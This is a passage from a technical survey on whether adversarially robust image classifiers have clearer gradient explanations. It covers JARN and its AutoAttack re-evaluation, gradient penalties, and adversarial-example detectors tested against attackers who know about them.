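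High alignment doesn't guarantee robustness. Adding a bias of −24 to the first classifier leaves its gradient map unchanged, so the alignment stays at 5, but the distance falls from 5 to 0.2. The bound still holds, because it only limits the distance from above. Robustness guarantees alignment only where the bias term is small. The classifier with gradient (4, −3) is as robust as the first one was before the −24 was added, but it has no alignment at all.

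Alignment also depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Suppose we subtract (2.88, 3.84) from every image and remove the bias of −24. The classifier's decisions and gradient stay the same, but the image becomes (0.12, 0.16) and the alignment becomes 0.2. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that shifts and other changes of representation affect the measure. They also point out that black regions of an MNIST digit add nothing to $x \cdot g$, whatever the map shows there.

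### How far the link holds in deep networks

To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which is another way to make them more robust. They varied the penalty to produce 16 MNIST networks and a series of ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images per network.

On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

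The results for individual images are less encouraging. Images further from the boundary had clearly higher alignment within one MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network. Error in the linearised distance does not explain this, since it closely tracked the distances that the C&W attack found on both datasets. So on ImageNet, the alignment of a single photograph's gradient is almost useless for predicting how easily an attacker could change the photograph's label.

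The average can rise without such a correlation because alignment is an absolute value. On the ImageNet network, $x \cdot g/\|g\|$ had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. A higher median alignment means only that these values lie further from zero in both directions.

Etmann and colleagues trace the difference between the datasets to the bias term. On ImageNet, $|x \cdot g|$ grew from about 40% of the lead to almost 100% as the networks became more robust. (This result is labelled "MNIST" in the paper's text but ImageNet in the figure caption.) On MNIST, the share was close to 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4, then fell below 50%, and the alignment levelled off at about the same point. They conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear. If so, the gain in alignment came partly from the networks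 becoming more like the toy classifier without a bias, and only partly from robustness itself.

### The direction of the nearest boundary

A viewer might want an explanation to resemble the image, but a gradient can also be useful because it shows which change would alter the decision. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) uses "normal" in the geometric sense, meaning at right angles to a surface. In a linear model, the gradient is normal to the decision boundary and so gives the direction of the shortest path across it.

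The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image is normal to the boundary that would exist if the linear function the network computes around that image applied everywhere, but there may be no real boundary there. Wang and colleagues note that PGD's usual advantage over FGSM suggests that the real boundary is often missing.

Wang and colleagues argue that robust networks have clearer gradients because their boundaries are smoother. If the gradient near an image changes by at most $\lambda$ for each unit of distance, then the gradient at the image differs from the normal of the nearest boundary piece by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that piece. A robust network's boundaries are further away, so $\lambda$ has to fall faster than the distance grows for this bound to tighten. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the link between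 robust labels and slowly changing gradients. Their own theorem about smoothing a network with random noise covers only networks with one layer.

The measurements support the idea more strongly than the theory does. Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point that PGD, Auto-PGD and C&W could find. On ImageNet, the average L2 difference was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. Some of this fall may be because robust networks have shorter gradients, since shorter vectors differ by less even if their directions are no closer.

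Comparing images within the ordinary ResNet-50 avoids differences between networks. Images whose gradient was closer to the boundary gradient tended to have maps that fitted the object better on two of four measures, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. On the other two measures, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07.

Wang and colleagues also used this idea to improve explanations of networks that are not robust. Their method computes integrated gradients from the nearest adversarial example instead of a black image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, this raised the share of the attribution inside the box around the object from 0.50 to 0.54, and the share of pixels in the box with positive scores from 0.51 to 0.87. The network did not change, so a better explanation method can produce a clear explanation without any gain in robustness.

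### Changes that no photograph contains

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the images instead of the boundary. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, among them. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible image, while a step off it adds a pattern that no photograph would contain.

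They call a model off-manifold robust if steps off the surface change its output much less than steps along it. For very small random noise, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. The reason is that noise $u$ changes the output by about $g \cdot u$, so the average squared change is proportional to $\|g\|^2$. The part of the noise off the surface interacts only with the off-surface part of the gradient, $g_{\text{off}}$. Its share of the change is therefore

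$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

Suppose natural images have two pixels that are always equally bright. A gradient of (3, 1) then splits into (2, 2) along the surface of natural images and (1, −1) off it. The off-surface part has a squared length of 2, out of 10 for the whole gradient, so its share is 0.2. A model with gradient (2, 2) has an off-surface share of zero. Its map also looks more sensible, because it gives equal weight to two pixels that are always equally bright.

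This equivalence comes close to restating the definition, so the explanation depends on two further claims, which Srinivas and colleagues present as hypotheses. One is that people find a gradient clear exactly when it highlights the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the backgrounds are unrelated to the class, these parts are the animals. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier, with perfect knowledge of how the images arise, would have such gradients. The masks that define these parts are of little use when backgrounds also help to identify the class, as they expect for large, diverse image collections.

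The other hypothesis is that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, although it penalises sensitivity equally in all directions. The proposed reason is that the network also has to classify the training images, which lie on the surface. It needs some sensitivity along the surface to separate the classes, but can lose sensitivity off the surface with little effect on classification.

In experiments with adversarial training, gradient penalties and smoothing, Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold robustness correlated well with gradient clarity. They measured clarity by comparing the gradients with those of generative models, which learn what natural images look like. The gradients were clearest at intermediate levels of robustness.

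Off-manifold robustness is also relative, so a model can be ten times less sensitive off the manifold than along it and still be easy to fool in both directions. On the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, even the most accurate possible classifier is easy to attack, because the attack changes the information the classifier correctly relies on.

### Better explanations or better-looking ones

If robust networks relied more on the object itself, most explanation methods should show this. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on twelve ImageNet networks, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. For each pair, it used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly.

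One of their tests draws a box around the highlighted area of the map and counts the box as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box is above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes for ResNet-50 and the number of architectures, out of five, where the robust version did better.

| Method | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Architectures where robust did better |
|---|---|---|---|
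| Input gradient | 36.5 | 54.1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 51.4 | 3 |
| SHAP | 36.3 | 52.2 | 4 |
| GradCAM | 66.1 | 67.2 | 4 |
| RISE | 52.6 | 65.8 | 5 |
| LIME | 45.5 | 47.0 | 1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 33.5 | 30.9 | 0 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 58.0 | 57.9 | 0 |

GradCAM is a version of CAM that works on any convolutional network. RISE and the three methods below it change parts of the image and record the effect on the output.

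Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust networks are easier to explain with methods based on the input gradient, but not with CAM-like methods or methods that alter the image. Results for methods that alter the image varied more than this conclusion suggests. RISE gained as much as the gradient methods on this test, while both Perturbation methods did worse on every architecture. RISE's gain disappeared on a coarser test, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

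GradCAM applied to the ordinary ResNet-50 locates the object more often than the input gradient does in the robust one. The ordinary network apparently already used the object, but its raw gradient showed this poorly. Adversarial training seems to make the gradient more readable without much changing which parts of the image the network uses. A gradient that points to a real boundary is still a more accurate explanation in Wang and colleagues' sense, even if it highlights the same object.

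Two popular measures, Deletion and Insertion, do not settle the matter. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the class's probability falls, while Insertion adds them to a blank image and measures how fast it rises. With every method, robust networks scored better than ordinary ones on Deletion and worse on Insertion. The robust ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.56, against 0.89 for the ordinary one, and lower confidence improves the Deletion score and worsens the Insertion score regardless of the map. Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues suggest that a better test would measure whether the maps help people do a task, but they did not run one.

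The comparison also included two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. These had about 77% accuracy on clean images and 69% to 74% under a seven-step PGD attack, while the ordinary adversarially trained version had 56% and 36%. If these figures are right, the most robust networks in the comparison had less clear gradients than the less robust one. But such a small loss of accuracy under attack is suspicious, and the figures need to be confirmed with a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, before they count as evidence against the link between robustness and clear gradients.

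All twelve networks are convolutional. Recent results for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, bear on the question only indirectly. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, supports an earlier finding that a smoothing method makes transformers both more robust and easier to interpret. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines maps decoded from a transformer's patches. These maps match the object in most models but are completely inverted in some, including models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The models with inverted maps are still highly accurate, so a model can classify well without having a sensible map.

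### Even explanations in malware detection

In malware detection, a robust model's explanation can look quite different from a clear image gradient. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied detectors that describe an app by more than a million yes/no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker adds a limited number of features to a malicious app until the detector accepts it, but doesn't remove any because that could break the malware.

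They expected robust detectors to spread their attributions evenly. One of their two measures of evenness divides the average size of the attributions by the largest. Attributions of (3, 3, 3, 3) have an evenness of 1, and attributions of (8, 2, 1, 1) have an evenness of 0.375. If these are the weights of a linear model, an attacker who changes one feature by 1 can move the model's output by up to 8 with the uneven weights, but by only 3 with the even ones.

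An L∞ attacker would do equally well against both models, because the weights add up to 12 in each. Training against an L∞ attack therefore favours dropping weak features, which concentrates the explanation, while training against an attack on a few features favours an even explanation. So explanations from robust models don't all look the same.

Melis and colleagues compared five classifiers on two collections of apps, Drebin and the newer Tesseract. For 1,000 malicious apps from each, they correlated how even the explanation was with a score for how well the classifier withstood the attack. With the gradient multiplied by the input as the explanation, the correlations for the first Drebin comparison ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. They were weaker for the linear classifiers on Tesseract, where the lowest was 0.18. The p-values for Tesseract are all below 0.01 according to the text, but some are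 listed only as "below 0.1" in the table.

The plain gradient did not reliably indicate robustness. In a linear model it is the same for every app, so it can't show which apps are easier to disguise. For the one non-linear classifier, the gradient's evenness had a correlation of −0.78 with robustness on Tesseract, whereas Melis and colleagues expected a positive correlation.

Their two worked examples also show that evenness is an imperfect guide to how hard an app is to disguise. Against Sec-SVM, a linear classifier that caps the size of every weight, an attacker had to add 31 features to disguise one malicious app and 39 to disguise another. Yet the first app, which was easier to disguise, had the more even explanation (0.66 against 0.53).

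Computing evenness takes little work because it needs no attack, and Melis and colleagues suggest using it to choose between classifiers, but only for attacks that change a few yes/no features. An attacker had to add more than 20 features on average before Sec-SVM failed, though its detection rate without an attack was slightly lower. Its cap on the weights evens out the explanation and limits the attacker, because in a linear model the weights determine both.

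## Whether training for clear explanations makes a model robust

Robust networks tend to have clear gradients, so several groups have trained networks to have clear gradients, hoping this would also make them robust. The approach is attractive partly because it could take less computation than adversarial training, which has to attack the training images repeatedly as the network changes. A method that only shapes the gradient could skip those attacks.

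The observation that robust networks have clear gradients doesn't show that clear gradients make a network robust, since fragile networks might have them too. Etmann and colleagues' theorem doesn't support that conclusion either, because increasing the alignment only raises an upper bound on the distance to the linearised boundary. The actual distance may be far below that bound, as it was for the linear classifier with a bias of −24.

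The theorem also relies on the gradient at the image itself, which may change a short distance away. Suppose an image has one pixel, "cat" leads by 1, and the lead falls by 2 for each unit that the pixel brightens. At that rate, the lead would reach zero, and the image would reach the boundary, at a distance of 0.5. But if the slope steepens to 100 once the pixel has moved by 0.01, the boundary is only about 0.02 away, even though the gradient map at the original image is the same in both cases.

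### How JARN shapes the gradient

The best-known attempt is JARN, which Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In JARN, the classifier's input gradient takes the place of the produced image. "Adversarially" in the name refers to this contest between networks, as plain JARN doesn't train on adversarial examples.

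One round of training has five steps:

1. JARN adds random noise of up to $\epsilon$ to each pixel of a training image and computes the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{cls}}$.
2. It computes the input gradient $J = \nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}$, which has the same shape as the image.
3. A small adaptor network turns $J$ into $J'$, whose values have a range more like that of pixels. Without the adaptor, the discriminator could recognise gradients by their range alone, and the classifier would learn little from the contest.
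4. The discriminator $D$ looks at training images and adapted gradients, and gives each a probability of being a real image.
5. JARN updates all three networks using the loss

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(J'))].$$

The discriminator is trained to raise $L_{\text{adv}}$ by telling images and gradients apart, and the adaptor is trained to lower it. The classifier minimises $L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, so it is trained both to label images correctly and to have gradients that look like photographs. Chan and colleagues used JARN for only the last quarter of training, which worked about as well as using it throughout. An epoch with JARN took 217 seconds, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

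Chan and colleagues prove that $L_{\text{adv}}$ reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient equals the image, and argue that the alignment is then as high as possible. But the discriminator receives one picture at a time, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ doesn't measure whether a gradient matches its own image. A classifier could reach the same minimum with gradients that look like other training images. The adaptor can also rescale the gradient, so minimising $L_{\text{adv}}$ doesn't directly make the gradient small. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical link is loose and rely on experiments to support their case.

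Chan and colleagues also observed that JARN's gradient maps cover more of the picture than those of an adversarially trained network, which concentrate around the object. JARN's discriminator rewards maps that resemble a photograph, including its background, and a map that reproduces the background does little to explain why the network answered "cat".

### JARN's own results

Chan and colleagues tested JARN on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

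| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with random noise | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Adversarial, seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 91.7 | 94.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial, FGSM, with JARN | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

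JARN did better than ordinary training under every attack, so Chan and colleagues concluded that clear gradients improve robustness. But JARN also includes random noise, which on its own accounts for about half of the 15.5%.

The 20-step figure also seems unlikely to be the lowest that JARN's accuracy can go. Going from 10 steps to 20 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 1.4 points but nearly halved JARN's. JARN's accuracy also fell steeply on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 57.5% at 5 steps to 37.7% at 10 and 26.8% at 20. Since accuracy was still falling this fast, the obvious next test is a longer attack.

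JARN's accuracy on MNIST looks too high. With a budget of 0.3, it kept 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD, less than a percentage point below its accuracy without an attack. When Croce and Hein tested nine other MNIST networks with AutoAttack at this budget, the best kept 94.0%. They didn't test JARN's MNIST network, so its 98.1% hasn't been checked in a comparable way.

Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking JARN with adversarial examples made on other networks. JARN's accuracy was higher under these attacks than under a direct attack, so they concluded that it doesn't rely on masking. But the direct attack was probably too weak. It lowered accuracy to 15.5%, while examples made on a second JARN network, trained from a different random start, lowered it to 17.4%. An attacker with the real network's gradients should usually gain more than that.

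### The re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein retrained JARN on CIFAR-10 with the official code and attacked it at the same budget of 8/255. The next table compares JARN with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

| Attack | JARN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 87.14 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 2.06 | 44.75 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.53 | 44.28 |
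| FAB | 58.13 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 71.43 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.26 | 44.04 |

FAB or Square Attack alone would suggest that JARN is more robust than adversarial training, but either version of Auto-PGD reverses that conclusion. Robustness should be judged by the lowest figure, 0.26%, which means that JARN withstood the suite on 26 of the 10,000 test images.

Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts was enough to break JARN, cutting its accuracy to 1.89% at either of two small step sizes. Accuracy was 9.67% with a step of $2\epsilon$, the size that tends to work best when a defence masks its gradients. So JARN's gradients evidently guided the attack well, and the original test had probably stopped too soon. The retrained network isn't the exact one Chan and colleagues tested, but its accuracy without an attack is almost the same, and differences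 between training runs are unlikely to explain a fall from 15.5% to under 2%.

### JARN combined with adversarial training

Croce and Hein didn't test the version of JARN that also trains on FGSM examples. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.7%, compared with 45.9% for seven-step adversarial training, and each training epoch took less than half as long. Its lead over adversarial training shrank as the attack grew stronger, from 9.5 points under FGSM to 0.8 under 20-step PGD, so the lead could disappear under AutoAttack.

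Chan and colleagues take this result as evidence that JARN adds robustness to adversarial training. The gain over FGSM training alone is large, since that network kept only 0.01% accuracy. But the random noise may again explain part of the gain. Wong and colleagues (2020) found that FGSM training works much better when each attack starts from a random point, and their network kept 43.2% accuracy in Croce and Hein's evaluation without any constraint on its gradient map. A fair control for JARN would combine FGSM training with random noise and leave out the discriminator.

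### Explanations as ready-made perturbations

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used explanations to avoid the computation needed to attack each training image. Shifting an image's pixels against the gradient map of its correct class approximates an attack. Their method takes a map from an already trained network, shifts each pixel by 8/255 against the map's sign, and trains a new network on the result with the correct label. Early in training most shifts are random, and later most are based on the map.

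This method uses another network's explanation as a substitute for an attack, rather than training the network to have a clear explanation. The substitute is poor because each image's map stays fixed while the new network's gradient keeps changing. For datasets with human-drawn boxes or outlines, Mangla and colleagues used those as the map. The "attack" then slightly darkens the object and brightens everything around it, regardless of the network's gradient.

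Under a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, half the budget used for JARN, the best version of the method kept 3.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.56% for training with random noise and 61.18% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, where the maps were human-drawn boxes, the method and random-noise training both kept 0.77% accuracy with a budget of 3/255.

The training made one of Mangla and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks robust to perturbations made from saliency maps, but not to other kinds. The network kept about 64% accuracy against the saliency-map perturbations, even at a budget of 16/255, but five-step PGD at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 4%.

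Mangla and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training and report gains of 1.5 to 3 points. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, however, was over TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, whose accuracy at 4/255 rose from 47.0% to 63.5%. Adding random noise to TRADES raised accuracy to 60.1%, so the maps contributed at most a few points.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

Other methods ask for a small gradient and expect clarity to come with it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*, trained networks to minimise

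$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2.$$

Ross argues in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) that training a model to have smoother gradients, with fewer extreme values, should make its explanations clearer and the model harder to attack. Many explanation methods instead smooth away the noise in a gradient map, which may hide a real weakness because an attacker uses the raw gradient.

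Ross and Doshi-Velez report that their networks resisted adversarial examples generated using other models. People also found the networks' mistakes under attack more reasonable, which suggests that the perturbations had begun to look like features of the wrong class. Neither finding shows that the networks resist a direct attack. When Chan and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM and 0% under 10-step PGD. Their network was 95.7% accurate without an attack, higher than the ordinary network, so the penalty was probably weak. A stronger penalty might have made the network more robust.

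This defence helps more against FGSM than against PGD because penalising the gradient's length is similar to adversarial training against a single L2 step, which is weak against attacks that take more steps. The two are similar because, if the loss were linear around an image, the worst perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ would raise it by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. The network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust, since becoming more confident about its training images shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy on them.

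Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, avoid that loophole by penalising the gradients of the logits. Let $\|J\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in these gradients. They show that, if the network were linear around the image, the L2 distance to the nearest boundary would be at least

$$\frac{\min_{k \neq y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}.$$

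This is a lower bound on robustness, whereas Etmann and colleagues' alignment bound is an upper bound. Theory therefore gives more support to training for small gradients than for clear ones. But small gradients alone aren't enough, because dividing every logit by 10 shrinks the gradients without moving any decision boundary. The lower bound rises only if the gradients shrink proportionally more than the correct label's lead over the other labels.

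The floor also assumes that the gradient stays the same on the way to the boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured $\|J\|_F$ on MNIST images before and after a DeepFool attack. It rose from 0.140 to 0.188 in an ordinary network, but only from 0.141 to 0.143 in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore hardly changed the size of the gradient at the clean images, but kept it from growing much nearby.

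For robustness, a gradient that stays steady around an image may therefore matter more than one that looks clear or is small at the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) trained for this directly by penalising how quickly the loss gradient changes around each training image. Their two CIFAR-10 networks kept 38.5% and 33.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, less than Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network but far more than JARN.

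### Clearer gradients or smaller ones

The best evidence that clarity itself helps comes from Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They first trained a "teacher" network adversarially and computed its gradient map for every training image. They then trained a new network on clean images to minimise

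$$L - \lambda_d \cos(J_y, I) + \lambda_m \|J_y\|,$$

where $J_y$ is the gradient of the correct class's logit and $I$ is the teacher's map. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points the same way as the teacher's map, and the last term rewards a short one. This separates the gradient's pattern from its size, which JARN doesn't do.

Noack and colleagues also used SmoothGrad maps, made from 50 noisy copies of each image, and removed the maps' faint values. For comparison, they scrambled the pixels of some maps, took others from an ordinary network, and trained one network with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises only the size of the gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 40-step PGD attacks with two L∞ budgets.

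| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (the teacher) | 90.3 | 59.4 | 25.4 |
| Teacher's SmoothGrad maps | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
| Teacher's plain gradient maps | 85.4 | 39.9 | 8.2 |
| Teacher's SmoothGrad maps, scrambled | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary network's plain gradient maps | 81.4 | 16.7 | 0.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |

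A small gradient accounts for some of the robustness, since even training with scrambled maps did far better at 4/255 than ordinary training, which kept 0.7%. But gradient size can't explain why intact maps did so much better than scrambled ones. Jacobian regularisation produced smaller gradients than the teacher's maps but less robustness. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of each map's pixels. The more they scrambled, the smaller the gradients became and the less robust the network was.

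The gradient's pattern should matter because a network can't tell cats from dogs with an arbitrarily short gradient, and the gradient can be shortest when it points along the difference between the two classes. Suppose that typical cats and dogs differ by (4, 3) in two pixels. A gradient of length 1 along that direction gives them scores 5 apart. A gradient that uses only the first pixel needs a length of 1.25 to do the same, so the worst L2 perturbation of a given small size changes the score by 25% more. By this reasoning, JARN's gradients are longer than necessary if they reproduce the background.

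The experiment can't show whether the maps help because they are clear or because they come from a robust network. A map from the teacher shows the new network which pixels a robust classifier relies on, whether or not a person finds the map clear. Noack and colleagues argue that more than copying must be involved, because SmoothGrad maps are easier to read than plain gradients and also gave better results. But a SmoothGrad map also summarises the teacher's behaviour at 50 points around the image instead of one, so the better results may still come from copying.

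They also point out that the new network sometimes beat its teacher. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.25, it kept 41.2% accuracy and the teacher 32.1%. The teacher had been trained against L2 attacks, not L∞ ones. With a budget of 0.30, the new network kept 11.5% and the teacher 5.5%, but the network trained on scrambled maps kept 7.6%, so beating the teacher there didn't require a clear map.

A better test of clarity would take the target maps from something other than a robust classifier. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) did this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, taking some of the targets from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They report that networks with perceptually aligned gradients became more robust. The interpretability-aware training of Boopathy and colleagues (2020) is less relevant to clarity because it teaches the network to keep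 its explanations stable, and a stable explanation can still be unclear. It also still attacks the training images, searching for perturbations that change their explanations.

Noack and colleagues don't propose their method as a practical defence, since anyone who has the robust teacher could use it instead. With a teacher trained against larger perturbations, their best network kept 18.8% accuracy at 8/255, while the teacher kept 38.4%. These figures are averages over three restarts of PGD, which is more lenient than counting an image as misclassified if any restart succeeds. JARN's 15.5% also came from PGD, so the 14.3% and 18.8% may fall a long way under AutoAttack. The gap between the networks trained with intact and scrambled maps is stronger evidence, because both faced the same attack, but it too could shrink if the intact maps only made PGD less effective.

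## How newer detectors fare against attackers who know them

Training for clear explanations has produced little robustness confirmed by strong attacks. A defender can instead leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect and reject attacked inputs. Several papers since 2024 introduce a detector and test it against an attacker who knows about it, which the original papers on SHAP signatures and AmI did not do. The share of attacks that got past the detector ranged from 0% to more than 95%, probably in large part because the tests differed.

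### Activations instead of explanations

None of these detectors uses an attribution map, so the results apply to explanation-based detectors only by analogy, as with the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses "saliency thresholds", but saliency here means how strongly the first layer of neurons responds to each part of the image, whatever label the network gives. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* compares activations at different layers, and *GraphRectify* uses activations from four layers. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses activations only to make training examples for a second network. RADAR, which Lapid and colleagues trained against orthogonal steps, is a network that takes the image itself as input.

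### SpaNN and the cost of hiding a patch

SpaNN looks for adversarial patches, such as a printed sticker that stops a camera system from detecting a person. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the image, so the usual norm budgets don't apply.

SpaNN adds up the first-layer activations at each position, then marks every position where the total is at least a threshold fraction of the largest total. It repeats this for 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95. At each threshold, it counts the marked positions, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and records the number of clusters and how far they spread. A small network then uses how these measurements change with the threshold to classify the image.

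Suppose a clean map has the values 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and a map with a patch has 10, 10, 10, 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2.

| Threshold | Positions marked, clean | Positions marked, patched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.55 the two maps look similar, but the count keeps falling for the clean map and levels off for the patched one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't depend on a single threshold, because an attacker can adapt a patch to any one of them.

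Against attackers unaware of the detector, SpaNN works nearly as well with a few thresholds as with many. On INRIA, a set of photographs of people, it classified 95.0% of the images correctly with four thresholds and 97.6% with 20. The case for using many thresholds therefore depends mostly on whether they help against defence-aware attacks. The most direct test would be to run the same defence-aware attack against versions with one threshold and with 20.

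For their defence-aware test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(p) + \gamma\,S(p),$$

where $L$ is low when the patch $p$ hides people from the object-detection network, $S$ is SpaNN's average score, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying undetected. They made five patches for each of seven values of $\gamma$ and tested them on INRIA. As $\gamma$ rose, the patches hid fewer people. Where the attack did reduce SpaNN's detection rate, its effectiveness fell faster, and they conclude that SpaNN is robust to this attacker.

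This comparison doesn't show whether the attacker gained, because separate curves for effectiveness and detection don't give the share of images on which the patch works and SpaNN misses it. Suppose an ordinary patch works on 80% of images and SpaNN detects it on 95%. At most 5% of the attacks then both work and go undetected. Now suppose a stealthier patch works on only 40% of images and SpaNN detects it on 70%. Effectiveness has fallen by 40 points and detection by only 25, but up to 30% of the attacks could now succeed undetected.

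Thresholding and clustering also have no useful derivative, so the attacker needs a substitute gradient, as in BPDA. A poor substitute would make hiding a patch look harder than it is.

The stealthier patches also got past detectors they were not designed to evade. Two of these, Themis and Jedi, raise an alarm only if covering a suspicious area changes the network's output. They can't detect a patch that has no effect, so their detection rates may have fallen partly because the patches had become weaker.

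### Looking for a jump between layers

*A Few Large Shifts* is based on the observation that an attack's effect on the activations tends to jump at one or two layers instead of growing evenly. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the growth at one or more layers exceeded its normal range for 88% of attacked images, but only 4% of images altered by cropping, flipping or random noise.

Measuring that growth requires the original image, which a detector doesn't have, so the detector uses two other scores. For the first, small networks trained on clean images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. This score is high if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For the second, the detector slightly transforms the image and checks how much the output changes compared with the inner activations. This score is high if the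 output changes much more.

The combined score detected AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.9999 when the attack ignored the detector. Under a joint attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the system's robust accuracy was between 20.72% and 23.39% at a 5% false-positive rate, depending on the weight $\lambda$. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack does not both change the label and pass the detector.

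The detector keeps some value under this attack. Robust accuracy was about 21–23% at this threshold and 69–75% at one that rejects half of all clean images. If attacked images scored the same as clean ones, those figures would be 5% and 50%. But the system is not secure, since it fails on nearly four in five attacked images at this threshold.

The more sophisticated attack, which uses orthogonal steps, left a robust accuracy of 33.7% at the same budget and false-positive rate. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have overestimated robustness by at least 10 points. In this detector, changing the label conflicts with lowering the first score. Across 1,000 attacked images, the median cosine between the directions that achieve these two goals was −0.76. At that angle, a step orthogonal to the score's gradient makes only about 65% as much progress towards the wrong label as a step of the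 same length taken directly towards it.

Robust accuracy rose to between 93.3% and 93.6% when the underlying classifier was adversarially trained. Some improvement is plausible because changing a robust classifier's label uses up most of the perturbation budget and leaves little for evading the detector, but the size of the improvement is surprising. At this budget, AutoAttack causes Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to misclassify about half of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. If this classifier were similar, the detector would have to stop nearly nine in ten of those attacks to reach this accuracy, but it stops only about one in five on an ordinary classifier.

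### A verifier trained on joint attacks

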